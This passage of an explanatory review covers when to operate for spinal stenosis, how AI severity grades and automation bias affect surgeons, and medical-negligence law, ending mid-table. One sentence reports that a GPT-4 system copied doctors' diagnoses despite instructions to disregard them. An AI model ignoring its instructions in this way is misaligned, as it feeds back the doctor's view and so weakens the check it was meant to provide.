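The *Multidisciplinary expert consensus on clinical diagnosis and therapies for low back pain* weakly recommends decompression, and only for patients with claudication or pain along a nerve who have had adequate non-surgical treatment, so a severe scan alone does not qualify anyone. SUcceSS, the Australian trial that compares decompression with placebo surgery, has more specific entry rules. Its registry entry, ANZCTR's *SUcceSS* (2017), requires at least three months of claudication, a Schizas grade of B, C or D, and no improvement with non-surgical treatment. The trial excludes people whose hip or leg arteries could explain the pain, and people whose weakness interferes with walking. Grade B is "moderate", so both readings of the 68-year-old's scan could qualify, and the disagreement between them would not affect entry.

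The largest trial comparing surgery with other treatment is the Spine Patient Outcomes Research Trial (SPORT), which enrolled patients at 13 American clinics. According to the review *Lumbar Spinal Stenosis*, the randomised comparison was inconclusive because so many patients switched treatments. When the researchers compared patients by the treatment they actually received, surgery had better results for pain and function for up to four years. That comparison is easier to interpret but less trustworthy, because patients who choose surgery may differ from those who avoid it, and they rated their own results.

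The placebo trial should help with this, since neither the patients nor the people assessing them know who had bone removed. Enrollment has been slow, with the first patient enrolled in January 2019 and the registry listing 71 of a planned 160. Until the results are available, nobody knows how much of the improvement after decompression comes from removing bone.

### When to operate on the neck

Narrowing of the spinal canal in the neck can press on the spinal cord itself and cause cervical myelopathy. This is the leading cause of spinal cord dysfunction in older adults, according to WashU's *Clinically informed AI outperforms foundation models in spinal cord disease prediction*, and doctors often take years to diagnose it. Early signs include clumsy hands, an unsteady walk and overly brisk reflexes. A surgeon who is thinking only about the lower back could misread some of these signs. For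 instance, a wide-based gait raises the probability of lumbar stenosis in the table above, but its cause may be in the neck.

Doctors measure the severity of myelopathy with the modified Japanese Orthopaedic Association (mJOA) score. A healthy person scores 18 points: 5 for using the hands, 7 for using the legs, 3 for sensation in the hands and 3 for bladder control. Scores of 15 to 17 count as mild, 12 to 14 as moderate and 11 or less as severe. Grading software uses the same three words for narrowing on a neck scan, but the mJOA grades describe what the patient can do, so someone can have "severe" narrowing and "mild" myelopathy. Arthritic hands or an old stroke will also lower the score, even if the myelopathy is no worse.

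A 2017 guideline from AO Spine and the Cervical Spine Research Society bases treatment on the mJOA score and recommends surgery for moderate and severe myelopathy. For mild myelopathy, it allows either surgery or supervised rehabilitation, with an operation if the patient gets worse. It advises against preventive surgery for people who have a compressed cord on scans but no signs of myelopathy or of an affected nerve root. There is little evidence from randomised trials, and a small Czech trial in milder disease found no clear advantage for surgery. The main reason to operate early is that cord damage may be permanent, so surgeons operate on the neck mainly to stop decline. A few lost points on the mJOA score can therefore justify an operation more readily than a similar loss would in the lower back.

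### The emergency

Waiting to see what happens is reasonable for most patients with lumbar stenosis but dangerous in cauda equina syndrome, in which something presses on the bundle of nerve roots below the end of the spinal cord. The usual cause is a large herniated disc, but severe stenosis can also cause it. These roots serve the bladder, bowel and the skin between the legs, and continued pressure can damage them permanently.

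In *Can Cauda Equina Be Missed On An MRI?* (2026), the British law firm JMW describes cauda equina syndrome as a clinical diagnosis that requires both warning symptoms, such as difficulty passing urine or numbness around the saddle area, and compression on a scan. The UK's national pathway calls for an emergency MRI within four hours of the request. Even then, JMW sees cases in which the person reading the scan misses the compression, and others in which they see it but wrongly judge it too slight to explain the symptoms.

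An AI grade could encourage the second kind of error. A canal graded "moderate" is an everyday finding in a patient who can walk half a mile, but a patient with the same canal who has stopped feeling the need to urinate may need surgery that night. Software that receives only the images will grade the two alike. Some patients with warning symptoms have no significant compression on their scans, and operating would not help them. JMW, which earns its income from such claims and sees only the cases that go wrong, reports that the more common failure comes earlier, when nobody recognises the symptoms and orders a scan, which grading software cannot help with.

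### Working the invented case

Likelihood ratios make it possible to compare the grade with the other evidence. The surgeon starts with a probability that the narrowing is causing the leg pain, converts it to odds, multiplies by the ratio, and converts back:

odds = probability / (1 − probability)

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

As an illustration, if the patient's age and pain on walking gave a starting probability of 60%, the odds would be 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. A test result with a likelihood ratio of 0.4 would reduce the odds to 0.6, a probability of about 38%.

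The published ratio for normal strength is 0.69, a much weaker result. It lowers the odds from 1.5 to 1.04 and the probability from 60% to 51%. Normal ankle reflexes have the same ratio, and multiplying the odds by it again would give a probability of 42%. But strength and reflexes depend on some of the same nerve roots, so the second finding partly repeats the first, and the true probability lies between 42% and 51%.

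For the grade, the Japanese volunteers give a rough ratio. Severe narrowing was present in 52 of the 92 people with the syndrome (57%) and in 236 of the 876 without it (27%), for a ratio of 2.1. The ratio for moderate narrowing is 0.83. Starting from 51%, the surgeon can compare what the dispute over the grade is worth with what one further question is worth:

| What the surgeon learns | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the narrowing causes the pain |
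|---|---|---|
| The canal is severely narrow | 2.1 | 68% |
| The canal is moderately narrow | 0.83 | 46% |
| The pain eases on bending forward | 6.4 | 87% |
| The pain does not ease on bending forward | 0.52 | 35% |

Settling the grade changes the estimated probability by 22 percentage points, while asking whether bending forward brings relief changes it by 52. This comparison is rough, because the lowest published likelihood ratio for relief on bending, 1.41, would reduce the 87% to 59%. The figures for the grade probably also overstate how much it helps, since Maeda and colleagues required narrowing on the scan to diagnose the syndrome and studied volunteers rather than patients in a surgeon's clinic. Still, asking about posture is probably a better use of a surgeon's time than deciding whether the narrowing is moderate or severe.

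### Counting the same scan twice

If the radiologist had also graded the canal "severe", the probability should stay near 68%, or perhaps rise slightly above it. Both grades come from the same images, so multiplying by 2.1 twice, which would take 51% to 82%, would wrongly count them as separate pieces of evidence. Agreement between the two readers makes a misreading less likely, which could justify a slight rise because the 2.1 comes from one surgeon's imperfect readings. But even a perfect reading would establish only the canal's true shape, not whether a canal of that shape is causing this patient's pain.

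The surgeon's look at the scan is a third reading of the same images. If the developer trained the software on radiologists' reports, it may reproduce their habits, which would make its agreement with a radiologist even less informative.

The same error can occur in the starting probability. If the surgeon estimated 60% after reading a referral letter that mentioned "severe stenosis on MRI", that estimate already includes the scan, and applying the grade counts it again. The safest practice is to form a view from the history and examination before opening the scan or its grade, although surgeons in busy clinics seldom work in that order.

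### When the grade and the examination conflict

In the invented case, the software's grade suggests more severe disease than the examination does. The surgeon should first check that the software graded the right level and that this level could account for pain where the patient feels it. The surgeon should then fill in the missing history, above all how sitting and bending affect the pain and whether the patient has noticed any change in bladder function or saddle sensation. The surgeon should also feel the pulses in the feet and rotate the hips, because blocked arteries and arthritic hips are common at 68 and decompression treats neither.

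If the pain eases when the patient bends forward, limits walking and has persisted despite months of non-surgical treatment, an operation is defensible whether the narrowing of the canal is moderate or severe, provided that the patient wants it. If posture does not affect the pain, a grade of "severe" is not enough to justify surgery. Nerve tests or an injection may help when the answer is still unclear. If the patient's strength is normal, the surgeon can also wait, but should set a date to repeat the examination and tell the patient which symptoms to report at once. The patient in version B, who later loses strength in one foot, would depend on this follow-up.

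The software may also give a mild grade to a patient who has a weak foot. The surgeon then has to keep looking for the cause, which may be narrowing in a side channel that the software doesn't assess, or a problem in the neck or in a nerve in the leg. The search is urgent if the weakness is getting worse.

More capable software could do part of this work. The WashU team's models already use health records instead of scans, and after analysing data on more than 2 million people, the researchers think the models could help to identify myelopathy up to 30 months earlier. But a severity grade depends on the images alone, so the surgeon has to resolve any conflict between the images and the examination.

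## Does seeing the AI grade change the surgeon's judgement?

When the scan and the examination conflict, the surgeon has usually seen the AI grade already, and it may have affected how they read everything else. In experiments in other specialties, doctors often follow wrong advice from software. Researchers have studied surgeons much less, and nobody appears to have tested how a wrong severity grade affects a surgeon's decision to operate on a spine.

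### How a grade can mislead

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Hashimoto and colleagues count it among the risks that come from the surgeon rather than from faulty code or data. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (Vaishya and Vaish, 2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which someone follows a wrong output, from errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. In the invented case, if the canal is only moderately narrow, the surgeon would make an error of commission by booking the operation because of the AI's grade of "severe" without asking why the radiologist disagreed. The surgeon would make an error of omission by overlooking narrowing in a side channel because the software, which does not assess side channels, reported nothing there.

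Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first figure or category one sees. The surgeon should arrive at the same probability whether they learn first of the patient's normal strength or the AI's severe grade, because multiplying the likelihood ratios gives the same result in either order. An anchored surgeon would give a higher probability after reading the grade first than after examining the patient first.

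Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes, and to read unclear evidence the same way. A surgeon who has seen the AI grade "severe" might ask, "And it eases when you lean forward?", and hear a hesitant answer as a yes. This could do more damage than the grade itself, because the answer about posture should affect the decision more than the grade does. *Surgery is Thinking* (Cahill, MacAonghusa and Duffourc, 2026) describes a similar problem in keyhole surgery, where expectation and overconfidence can lead surgeons to see what they expect on the video.

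The opposite error, which researchers call algorithm aversion, is to dismiss correct advice. In version B, the surgeon may have rejected the grade because they trusted the radiologist and the software had been wrong before. If the canal was severely narrow, the surgeon ignored useful information. The advice against surgery could still have been sound, since severe narrowing alone does not justify an operation.

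A reasonable surgeon learns from a good tool, so leaning towards operating after reading an AI grade of "severe" isn't necessarily a sign of bias. To show bias, researchers need cases where they know the advice is wrong, or where they can compare doctors who saw the advice with doctors who did not.

### Experiments with surgeons

Surgeons disagree about when to operate even without seeing an AI grade. HealthExec's *Surgeons' perceptions of risk of operations vary widely* describes a study in which more than 750 surgeons read four descriptions of patients with abdominal emergencies such as appendicitis. In three of the four cases, they were almost evenly split on whether to recommend an operation. With surgeons this divided, even a grade that influences them slightly could change the advice many patients receive.

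The best evidence on whether such a push works comes from urology. *The effect of visual and numeric risk information on surgeon behavior* describes a randomised experiment that used written cases, including prostate cancer, and a risk display designed with help from a panel of urologists. A follow-up abstract, *Gist overrides numeric risk perception in surgical decision-making*, reports that the display brought surgeons' estimates of risk closer together but did not change their recommendations for surgery. The researchers attribute this to surgeons deciding partly by intuition, relying more on the gist of a risk (roughly, "this is dangerous") than on the number.

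This result is only partly reassuring about AI grades. If numbers have little effect because surgeons think in gists, a grade such as "severe" might have more effect because it is already a gist. Nobody seems to have compared the effects of numbers and grades. The experiment also gave surgeons information meant to be accurate, so it cannot show whether they would notice an error.

In a survey about stomach cancer, surgeons answered questions about when a tumour can be removed, then answered them again after seeing answers they knew came from ChatGPT. *A Step Toward a Global Consensus on Gastric Cancer Resectability* reports a drift towards more cautious, guideline-based answers, mainly in complex or borderline scenarios. Many of the changes were small enough to be due to chance, and on one question agreement went from 79.7% to 79.2%. Some of the drift could also have come from answering the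 questions a second time.

Heart surgeons were less critical of AI when they had to judge its reasoning. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a study by Leon and colleagues in which surgeons rated five language models' answers to 15 complex cases, then could revise their ratings after seeing experts' reference answers. They changed 7.57% of ratings from favourable to unfavourable and 2.59% the other way, so their first ratings had more often been too generous than too harsh. Most ratings did not change, and the reference answers may also have anchored the surgeons' judgement. Still, the study suggests that surgeons can miss plausible errors in their own field.

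Mass General, a Boston hospital, describes a survey in which 55% of orthopaedic surgeons thought they would be likely to change a patient's management if a risk model's prediction differed from theirs and they trusted its data. The respondents were probably more enthusiastic about such models than most of their colleagues. Kingwell (2020), who compared spine surgeons' predictions of complications with and without a machine-learning model, noted that little research existed on how these models affect surgeons' assessments of risk.

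### What happens when the advice is wrong

Recent trials outside surgery have deliberately given doctors AI advice containing errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports one that ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors averaged 73.3% on a score for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others.

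These averages probably understate how much a wrong recommendation matters. The recommendations contained errors in only half of the cases, so if the two groups did equally well on the rest, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. All participants had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may have helped, but wrong recommendations still lowered scores.

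A 2026 experiment in *PLOS Digital Health* more closely resembles the situation of a surgeon whose examination disagrees with the AI grade. Doctors judged how well a treatment for a fictitious disease worked in patients whom an AI system had wrongly labelled as highly or barely sensitive to it. DHInsights, a digital-health news site, reports that doctors tended to trust the label even when the results they saw contradicted it.

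*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an older study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays). Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
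|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

According to the review, these figures should not be applied directly to practice, partly because no real AI system was involved and the researchers chose the error rate. But that rate, 12 wrong suggestions in 40 (30%), is about the share of "severe" grades that could be false alarms in a clinic like the one in Zurich.

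Wrong advice can do harm even when a tool improves accuracy overall. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people interpreting X-rays, accuracy rose by 13.4 points after correct feedback and fell by 4.8 points after incorrect feedback. At those rates, the feedback would improve accuracy on average if it were right more than about 26% of the time (4.8 / (4.8 + 13.4) = 0.26). For students, who gained 13.0 points and lost 9.6, the threshold would be about 42%.

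AI software tends to look better in tests of working products with their natural errors than in trials with planted errors. In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, surgical and radiology residents read children's X-rays with and without fracture-detection software. The software corrected a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of patients and led the resident to abandon a right one in 1.5%. A hospital could reasonably adopt a tool with that record, but for the 1.5%, the resident would have been right without it.

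### When doctors ignore good advice

Doctors also reject advice that would have helped them. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* studied the diagnosis of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In 16% of cases, examiners disregarded a correct suggestion from the software and made a wrong diagnosis. In only 8.3% did a correct suggestion lead them to correct an initial mistake. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct diagnosis that matched the software's, which is hard to explain by distrust of the software alone.

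*The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* reports a similar result in radiology, from a study of 959 injured patients. Radiologists who could choose whether to use the software missed 57 fractures that it had detected and found 37 that it had missed. Their overall accuracy was 93.4%, slightly below the software's 94.1% on its own. Because use was optional, the radiologists may never have looked at the output for some of the 57 fractures.

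Given these findings, telling surgeons to be more sceptical of AI grades in general would reduce errors like those the Pakistani doctors made, but it would also lead surgeons to reject more correct grades. To distrust the wrong grades in particular, surgeons need some sign of which ones are wrong.

### How far these results apply to surgery

The planted-error trials show that doctors, including trained and experienced ones, can be led to a wrong answer they would otherwise have avoided. The trials do not show how large this effect is for surgeons. Most participants diagnosed a written case or an image, and their answer was either right or wrong. A spine surgeon decides whether an operation is worthwhile, with the patient in the room and often weeks in advance, and can repeat the examination or ask the radiologist to look again. In the urology experiment, even information designed to influence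 surgeons did little to change their recommendations.

Other differences make a surgeon more vulnerable to the grade's influence. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to software more when its output is harder to check. Even a surgeon who reads spinal scans well would need to measure the canal or reapply the grading scale to verify a grade, and a busy clinic leaves little time for that. The surgeon also sees only a grade, such as "severe", with no reasons to challenge, whereas a chatbot gives fluent reasons that may persuade a doctor but that the doctor can also challenge.

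Surgeons are also unlikely to learn from the outcome of surgery that a grade was wrong. A patient who has surgery because of a wrong grade may improve anyway, or may have a disappointing result that could have many other causes. By contrast, a radiologist who misses a fracture may hear about it within days.

### Explanations, confidence ratings and judging first

One common proposal is for the software to explain its output, for example by highlighting the part of an image that led to it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. In the X-ray study, incorrect feedback reduced accuracy even though it included a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the suspicious area. For a spinal grade, an outline around the dural sac would help a surgeon notice that the software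 had measured the wrong level. It would not reveal that the cutoff for "severe" was too generous, and a neat outline might make the surgeon less likely to question the cutoff.

There is more encouraging evidence for showing doctors how reliable the AI is. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors trained in AI assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the design matched the Pakistani trial, but here every doctor faced the errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

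The traffic light averaged the ratings of three language models from different families rather than showing ChatGPT's own confidence. A hospital could imitate this by running a second grading system on the same scan, but two systems that learned from similar radiologists' reports might make the same mistakes and produce a misleading green light. The trial also tested the traffic light and the general accuracy figure together, so it cannot show which of them helped. Displaying a raw probability may be worse than displaying nothing if it looks too exact. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* warns that a figure with two decimal places can seem more certain than the data justify. The Zurich researchers' sets of possible grades, such as "moderate or severe", avoid that problem, but their effect on surgeons' decisions is unknown.

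A third proposal is for the doctor to record a judgement before seeing the software's. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared doctors who had to do this with doctors who saw the software's opinion first. The seventy doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, worked through written cases with a version of GPT-4, the language model behind ChatGPT at the time. The researchers had set it up to compare its reasoning with the doctor's. Doctors who answered first could revise their answers after seeing its opinion.

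Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first averaged 85% and those who made their own judgement before seeing it averaged 82%, a difference that could be due to chance (3.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). Both groups scored higher than the 75% that doctors had scored with conventional resources alone. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher than those who judged first.

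This does not refute the proposal, because the researchers planted no errors and the AI averaged 87% by itself. Relying on advice that good raises the score. Judging first is meant to protect the doctor when the advice is wrong, which the trial was not designed to measure. The trial does show a possible drawback of the protocol, since a doctor committed to a wrong answer may be slower to accept a right one. Among the doctors who judged first, seeing the AI's opinion raised the score for diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

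Everett and colleagues also found that the AI anchored on the doctor's answers. When it received them along with the case, its list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's in 48% of a sample of cases, despite instructions to disregard them, compared with 3% when it went first. Software given only the scan cannot copy the surgeon in this way, but a system also given the referral letter or the surgeon's notes could. Its agreement would then be weaker evidence for the surgeon's judgement than it seemed.

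Whether or not judging first improves accuracy, it can help the surgeon in the invented case see what led to the recommendation. If the surgeon writes "probably not surgery, pending the scan" before opening the grade and then recommends an operation, the note shows that the scan or its grade changed the surgeon's mind. Without the note, the surgeon may not know this, and may sincerely remember intending to operate all along.

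### Loss of skill

Automation bias affects decisions made with the software's help, whereas deskilling is a loss of ability that appears when doctors work without it. Measuring deskilling requires comparing how well doctors work unaided before and after a period of using AI.

The clearest measured example comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Vaishya and Vaish, citing a review by Heudel and colleagues, report that doctors found adenomas (growths that can become cancer) at a lower rate when they went back to working without AI after a period of using it. The decline is consistent with a loss of skill, but it could also reflect changes in the patients or the workload, and a before-and-after comparison cannot show whether the skill returns with practice.

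In orthopaedic surgery, the concern that AI will deskill surgeons still rests on argument. Vaishya and Vaish reason that surgeons gain expertise by repeatedly making decisions under uncertainty and finding out which were wrong, so a surgeon who always starts from the software's answer gets less of that practice. They want training programmes to hold regular "AI-off" assessments, in which trainees reach a diagnosis and plan without software and then compare it with the AI's, and they point to aviation, where pilots must keep practising manual flying. This is plausible, but their editorial contains no measurements of surgeons before and after using AI, and nobody has shown that AI-off assessments preserve a surgeon's judgement.

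The colonoscopy result may not apply to the decision to operate. Finding an adenoma is a visual task that a specialist repeats many times a week, so it is more like the radiologist's job than the surgeon's. A surgeon who relied on grades for years might well become worse at judging how narrow a canal is. But taking a history and examining the patient are more important skills, and the surgeon would lose them only if they stopped using them. The grade is no reason to stop unless the surgeon treats it as the whole answer.

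### Trainees and experienced surgeons

An experienced surgeon has seen many patients with severe scans and mild symptoms, and can check the AI's grade against those cases. A trainee has seen few such patients, and Vaishya and Vaish fear that the AI's recommendation will become the framework for the trainee's own thinking. The trainee may become good at checking answers without learning to produce them. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* makes the same point about operating: a trainee who follows continuous prompts can complete a procedure without gaining a lasting understanding of the anatomy or of what to do when something goes wrong.

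The experiments partly support this concern. In the mammogram study, when the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. In the X-ray study, students lost twice as much accuracy as the average participant. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of software for spotting a collapsed lung, cites evidence that the most junior readers also gain the most from correct advice. Keeping trainees away from the software would therefore deprive the group it helps most.

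However, experience is not a reliable safeguard. Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong in more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. Emergency specialists in the collapsed-lung study improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases with AI help, so they had been missing a lot without it. Experts in the Barrett's study more often abandoned a correct diagnosis that the software supported. A senior surgeon may catch more wrong grades than a trainee but also reject more right ones, though nobody has yet made this comparison in surgery.

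### Which wrong grades a surgeon could catch

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that catching an AI system's errors depends on how detectable the errors are as well as on the ability of the person checking. This matters for any policy that relies on human oversight. Some wrong spinal grades are easy to detect. If the software grades as "severe" a level that looks wide open, or one that could not cause pain where the patient feels it, a careful surgeon has a good chance of noticing a problem.

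A grade that is wrong by one category is much harder to catch. The examination may show that the grade matters little for this patient, but it will rarely show that the grade is wrong. To find that out, the surgeon has to recheck the images or ask someone else to. No available study shows how often surgeons do this or how often it catches the error.

In the invented case, the surgeon has a warning because the radiologist wrote "moderate" without seeing the software's grade. If the hospital had shown the radiologist that grade first, the mammogram study suggests the radiologist might well have written "severe" too. In that case, the surgeon would have received two matching reports and had no reason to question either.

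## When is the surgeon legally at fault for following or rejecting the grade?

After a bad result, the usual claim against a surgeon is negligence, which depends on whether the surgeon took reasonable care. A surgeon is therefore not automatically at fault for following a wrong grade or rejecting a right one. The patient must prove duty, breach, causation and harm.

Duty and harm are easy to prove in the invented case. The surgeon owed the 68-year-old a duty once they became doctor and patient, and a bad result from surgery or a weak foot is a harm. A lawsuit would be about breach and causation.

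### Proving that the decision caused the harm

In version A, the patient must show that a careful surgeon would probably not have operated, and that the patient would be better off without the operation. If the surgeon carelessly booked the operation without examining the patient, but an examination would have supported surgery, the claim fails because the carelessness made no difference.

In version B, the patient must show a more than 50% chance that an operation would have saved the strength in the foot. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's delay in diagnosing a cancer cut a man's estimated chance of long-term survival from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords, then the highest court in the UK, refused to compensate him because he would probably not have survived even with a prompt diagnosis. Some American states do compensate patients for a lost chance. There is little evidence on how often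 early decompression prevents weakness in someone who still has normal strength, so the patient in version B would depend heavily on an expert's estimate.

### Proving that the surgeon fell below the standard of care

American courts traditionally judged a doctor's care against the custom of the profession. Courts in some states now ask what a reasonable physician would have done (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*). Under either test, each side hires medical experts. Most claims settle before reaching a jury, but if a claim does reach one, the jury decides which experts to believe.

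Juries do not have to choose one correct treatment. In *Jones v. Chidester* (1992), a man had nerve damage and a dropped foot after an orthopaedic surgeon used a tourniquet on his leg. Pennsylvania's highest court held that a doctor may follow either of two schools of thought if a considerable number of respected professionals support the one chosen. But following custom does not always protect a doctor. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Washington Supreme Court found eye doctors negligent for not giving a 32-year-old a pressure test for glaucoma, although the profession did not routinely test people that young. The test was cheap and harmless, as is asking a patient whether leg pain eases on bending forward.

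In England, a judge decides these cases without a jury. Under *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what the doctor did as proper. *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) added that this opinion must withstand logical analysis. A judge can therefore reject an expert's view that has no sensible basis, though judges rarely do.

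Both countries' rules protect reasonable disagreement, and spine surgeons disagree widely on when to operate. The surgeon could probably find respected experts to defend the recommendation in version A, and others to defend version B's. A legal claim is more likely to focus on how the surgeon reached the decision. Few experts would support a surgeon who booked the operation on the software's grade alone, without taking a history or asking why the radiologist disagreed. If an expert did, an English judge could reject that opinion as illogical, since only 18% of the Japanese volunteers with severe narrowing had symptoms of stenosis.

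### The eight combinations

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, applied existing American law to doctors who receive AI advice. They considered eight scenarios, which differ in whether the advice is for standard or unusual care, whether it is right, and whether the doctor follows it. They found the doctor liable in only two of them.

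The table applies their analysis to the invented case. In the table, "severe" counts as a reason to operate, because a severity grade is not itself advice. "Right" means right for the patient, not just correct about the canal.

| | Care the AI favours | Right for the patient? | Surgeon's response | Result | Surgeon liable? | Invented case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard | Yes | Follows | Good | No | |
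| 2 | Standard | Yes | Rejects | Harm | Yes | B, if only surgery was acceptable |
| 3 | Standard | No | Follows | Harm | No | A, if surgery was acceptable |
| 4 | Standard | No | Rejects | Good | No | |
| 5 | Unusual | Yes | Follows | Good | No | |
| 6 | Unusual | Yes | Rejects | Harm | No | B, if waiting was acceptable |
| 7 | Unusual | No | Follows | Harm | Yes | A, if surgery was not acceptable |
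| 8 | Unusual | No | Rejects | Good | No | |

In both scenarios where the surgeon was liable, the surgeon departed from standard care and the patient was harmed. Price and colleagues assumed only one treatment was standard. For a 68-year-old with leg pain and normal strength, operating and waiting may both be standard. If so, the surgeon would not be liable in either version.

If the patient had never tried physiotherapy or other non-surgical treatment, operating would be hard to defend, and the word "severe" on the report would not excuse the surgeon. Version A would move from row 3 to row 7. If the foot had already been getting weaker when the surgeon advised waiting, the surgeon would be at fault for ignoring the weakness, with or without a grade. Version B would move from row 6 to row 2.

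### Why the analysis favours conventional care

According to the table, a doctor who gives standard care is not liable, whatever the software recommends. Doctors therefore have a legal reason to use AI only to confirm a decision to give standard care. Price and colleagues, quoted in Radiology Business, saw this as a problem because "current law incentivizes physicians to minimize the potential value of AI". If the software is sometimes correct when it recommends non-standard care, some patients will be worse off when their doctors give standard care instead.

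This would change if following AI became part of the standard of care. A surgeon who rejected a correct but unusual recommendation (row 6) could then be liable, and a surgeon who followed a wrong recommendation (row 7) could have a defence. Price and colleagues expected the defence to come first, according to HealthExec. Rules like the one in *Jones v. Chidester* still protect a doctor who keeps to older practice, as long as enough respected colleagues practise the same way.

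In focus groups described by Medical Economics (2025), 18 American and European surgeons did not regard AI as part of the current standard of care, though many expected it to become so. Guidelines, regulators' decisions and professional societies' recommendations will influence that change, but courts will mainly look at what competent surgeons do. *When Intuition Meets the Algorithm* (Basile, Bolcato and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI and the law in orthopaedics, predicts that surgeons will need stronger reasons for departing from an algorithm's recommendation once outside researchers have properly tested it. Spinal grading is still some way from that point because its accuracy varies so much on scans from other hospitals.

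### What courts have decided

No reported judgment appears to concern an AI grade and a decision to operate. Writing about Europe in February 2026, Basile and colleagues say there are no relevant court decisions on AI in orthopaedic decision-making. In the US, the head of The Doctors Company, a large malpractice insurer, has seen almost no lawsuits related to AI, according to KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026). *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 opinion article in which Sokol reports that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's health service, has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor. Those claims are allegations, and most such claims never lead to a judgment.

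Lawyers therefore have to argue from older cases about other tools doctors relied on. *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954) is a close parallel to a grade with a hidden error. Two men were paralysed after injections of spinal anaesthetic in 1947. Disinfectant had seeped into the glass ampoules through cracks too fine to see. The English Court of Appeal found no negligence, because nobody in the profession then knew of the danger. A doctor who ignored the risk after a textbook had published a warning would have been in a much weaker position.

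By the same reasoning, a surgeon is probably not negligent for missing a flaw in grading software that no competent surgeon could have known about. Fault is less clear when the flaw has been published. The FDA's summary for Remedy Logic's product reports that the software measured the dural sac less reliably in patients over 51. A patient's lawyer could argue that a surgeon treating a 68-year-old should have known this. The surgeon could reply that competent surgeons do not read regulatory summaries, and that checking the product was the hospital's job.

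In *Mulder v. Parke Davis* (1970), the Minnesota Supreme Court held that a doctor who harms a patient by departing from a drug manufacturer's instructions is presumed negligent unless there is a good explanation. The three spinal products that the FDA cleared in 2024 all require the user to confirm the measurements. If a court extended *Mulder* to software, a surgeon who followed an unconfirmed grade might have to explain why. The case could therefore be used against a surgeon who follows a grade as well as one who rejects it.

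English courts give guidelines less weight. In *Price v Cwm Taf University Health Board* (2019), a patient argued that a knee operation had gone against national guidelines. The High Court held that departing from such guidelines is not negligent in itself, although it may call for an explanation. An unconfirmed grade from one product should carry less weight than a national guideline, so this decision is unlikely to count against a surgeon who has a reason for rejecting the grade.

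The closest American case to one about grading software is *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems* (2023), a wrongful-death claim in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the software's developer avoided liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. That reasoning makes doctors the more likely target of claims, but it does not establish that a doctor who trusts a wrong result is negligent.

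### How potential jurors judge doctors who use AI

Because there are so few judgments, researchers have asked members of the public how they would decide. Tobia and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of about 2,000 American adults in March 2020 and analysed the answers of the 1,356 who passed their checks. Each participant read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as high, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed her. Participants rated, on a scale of 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the doctor's decision.

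Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults in 2023. They also tested 248 German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom the court appoints. A higher rating means that the decision seemed more reasonable:

| AI's advice and the doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
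|---|---|---|---|
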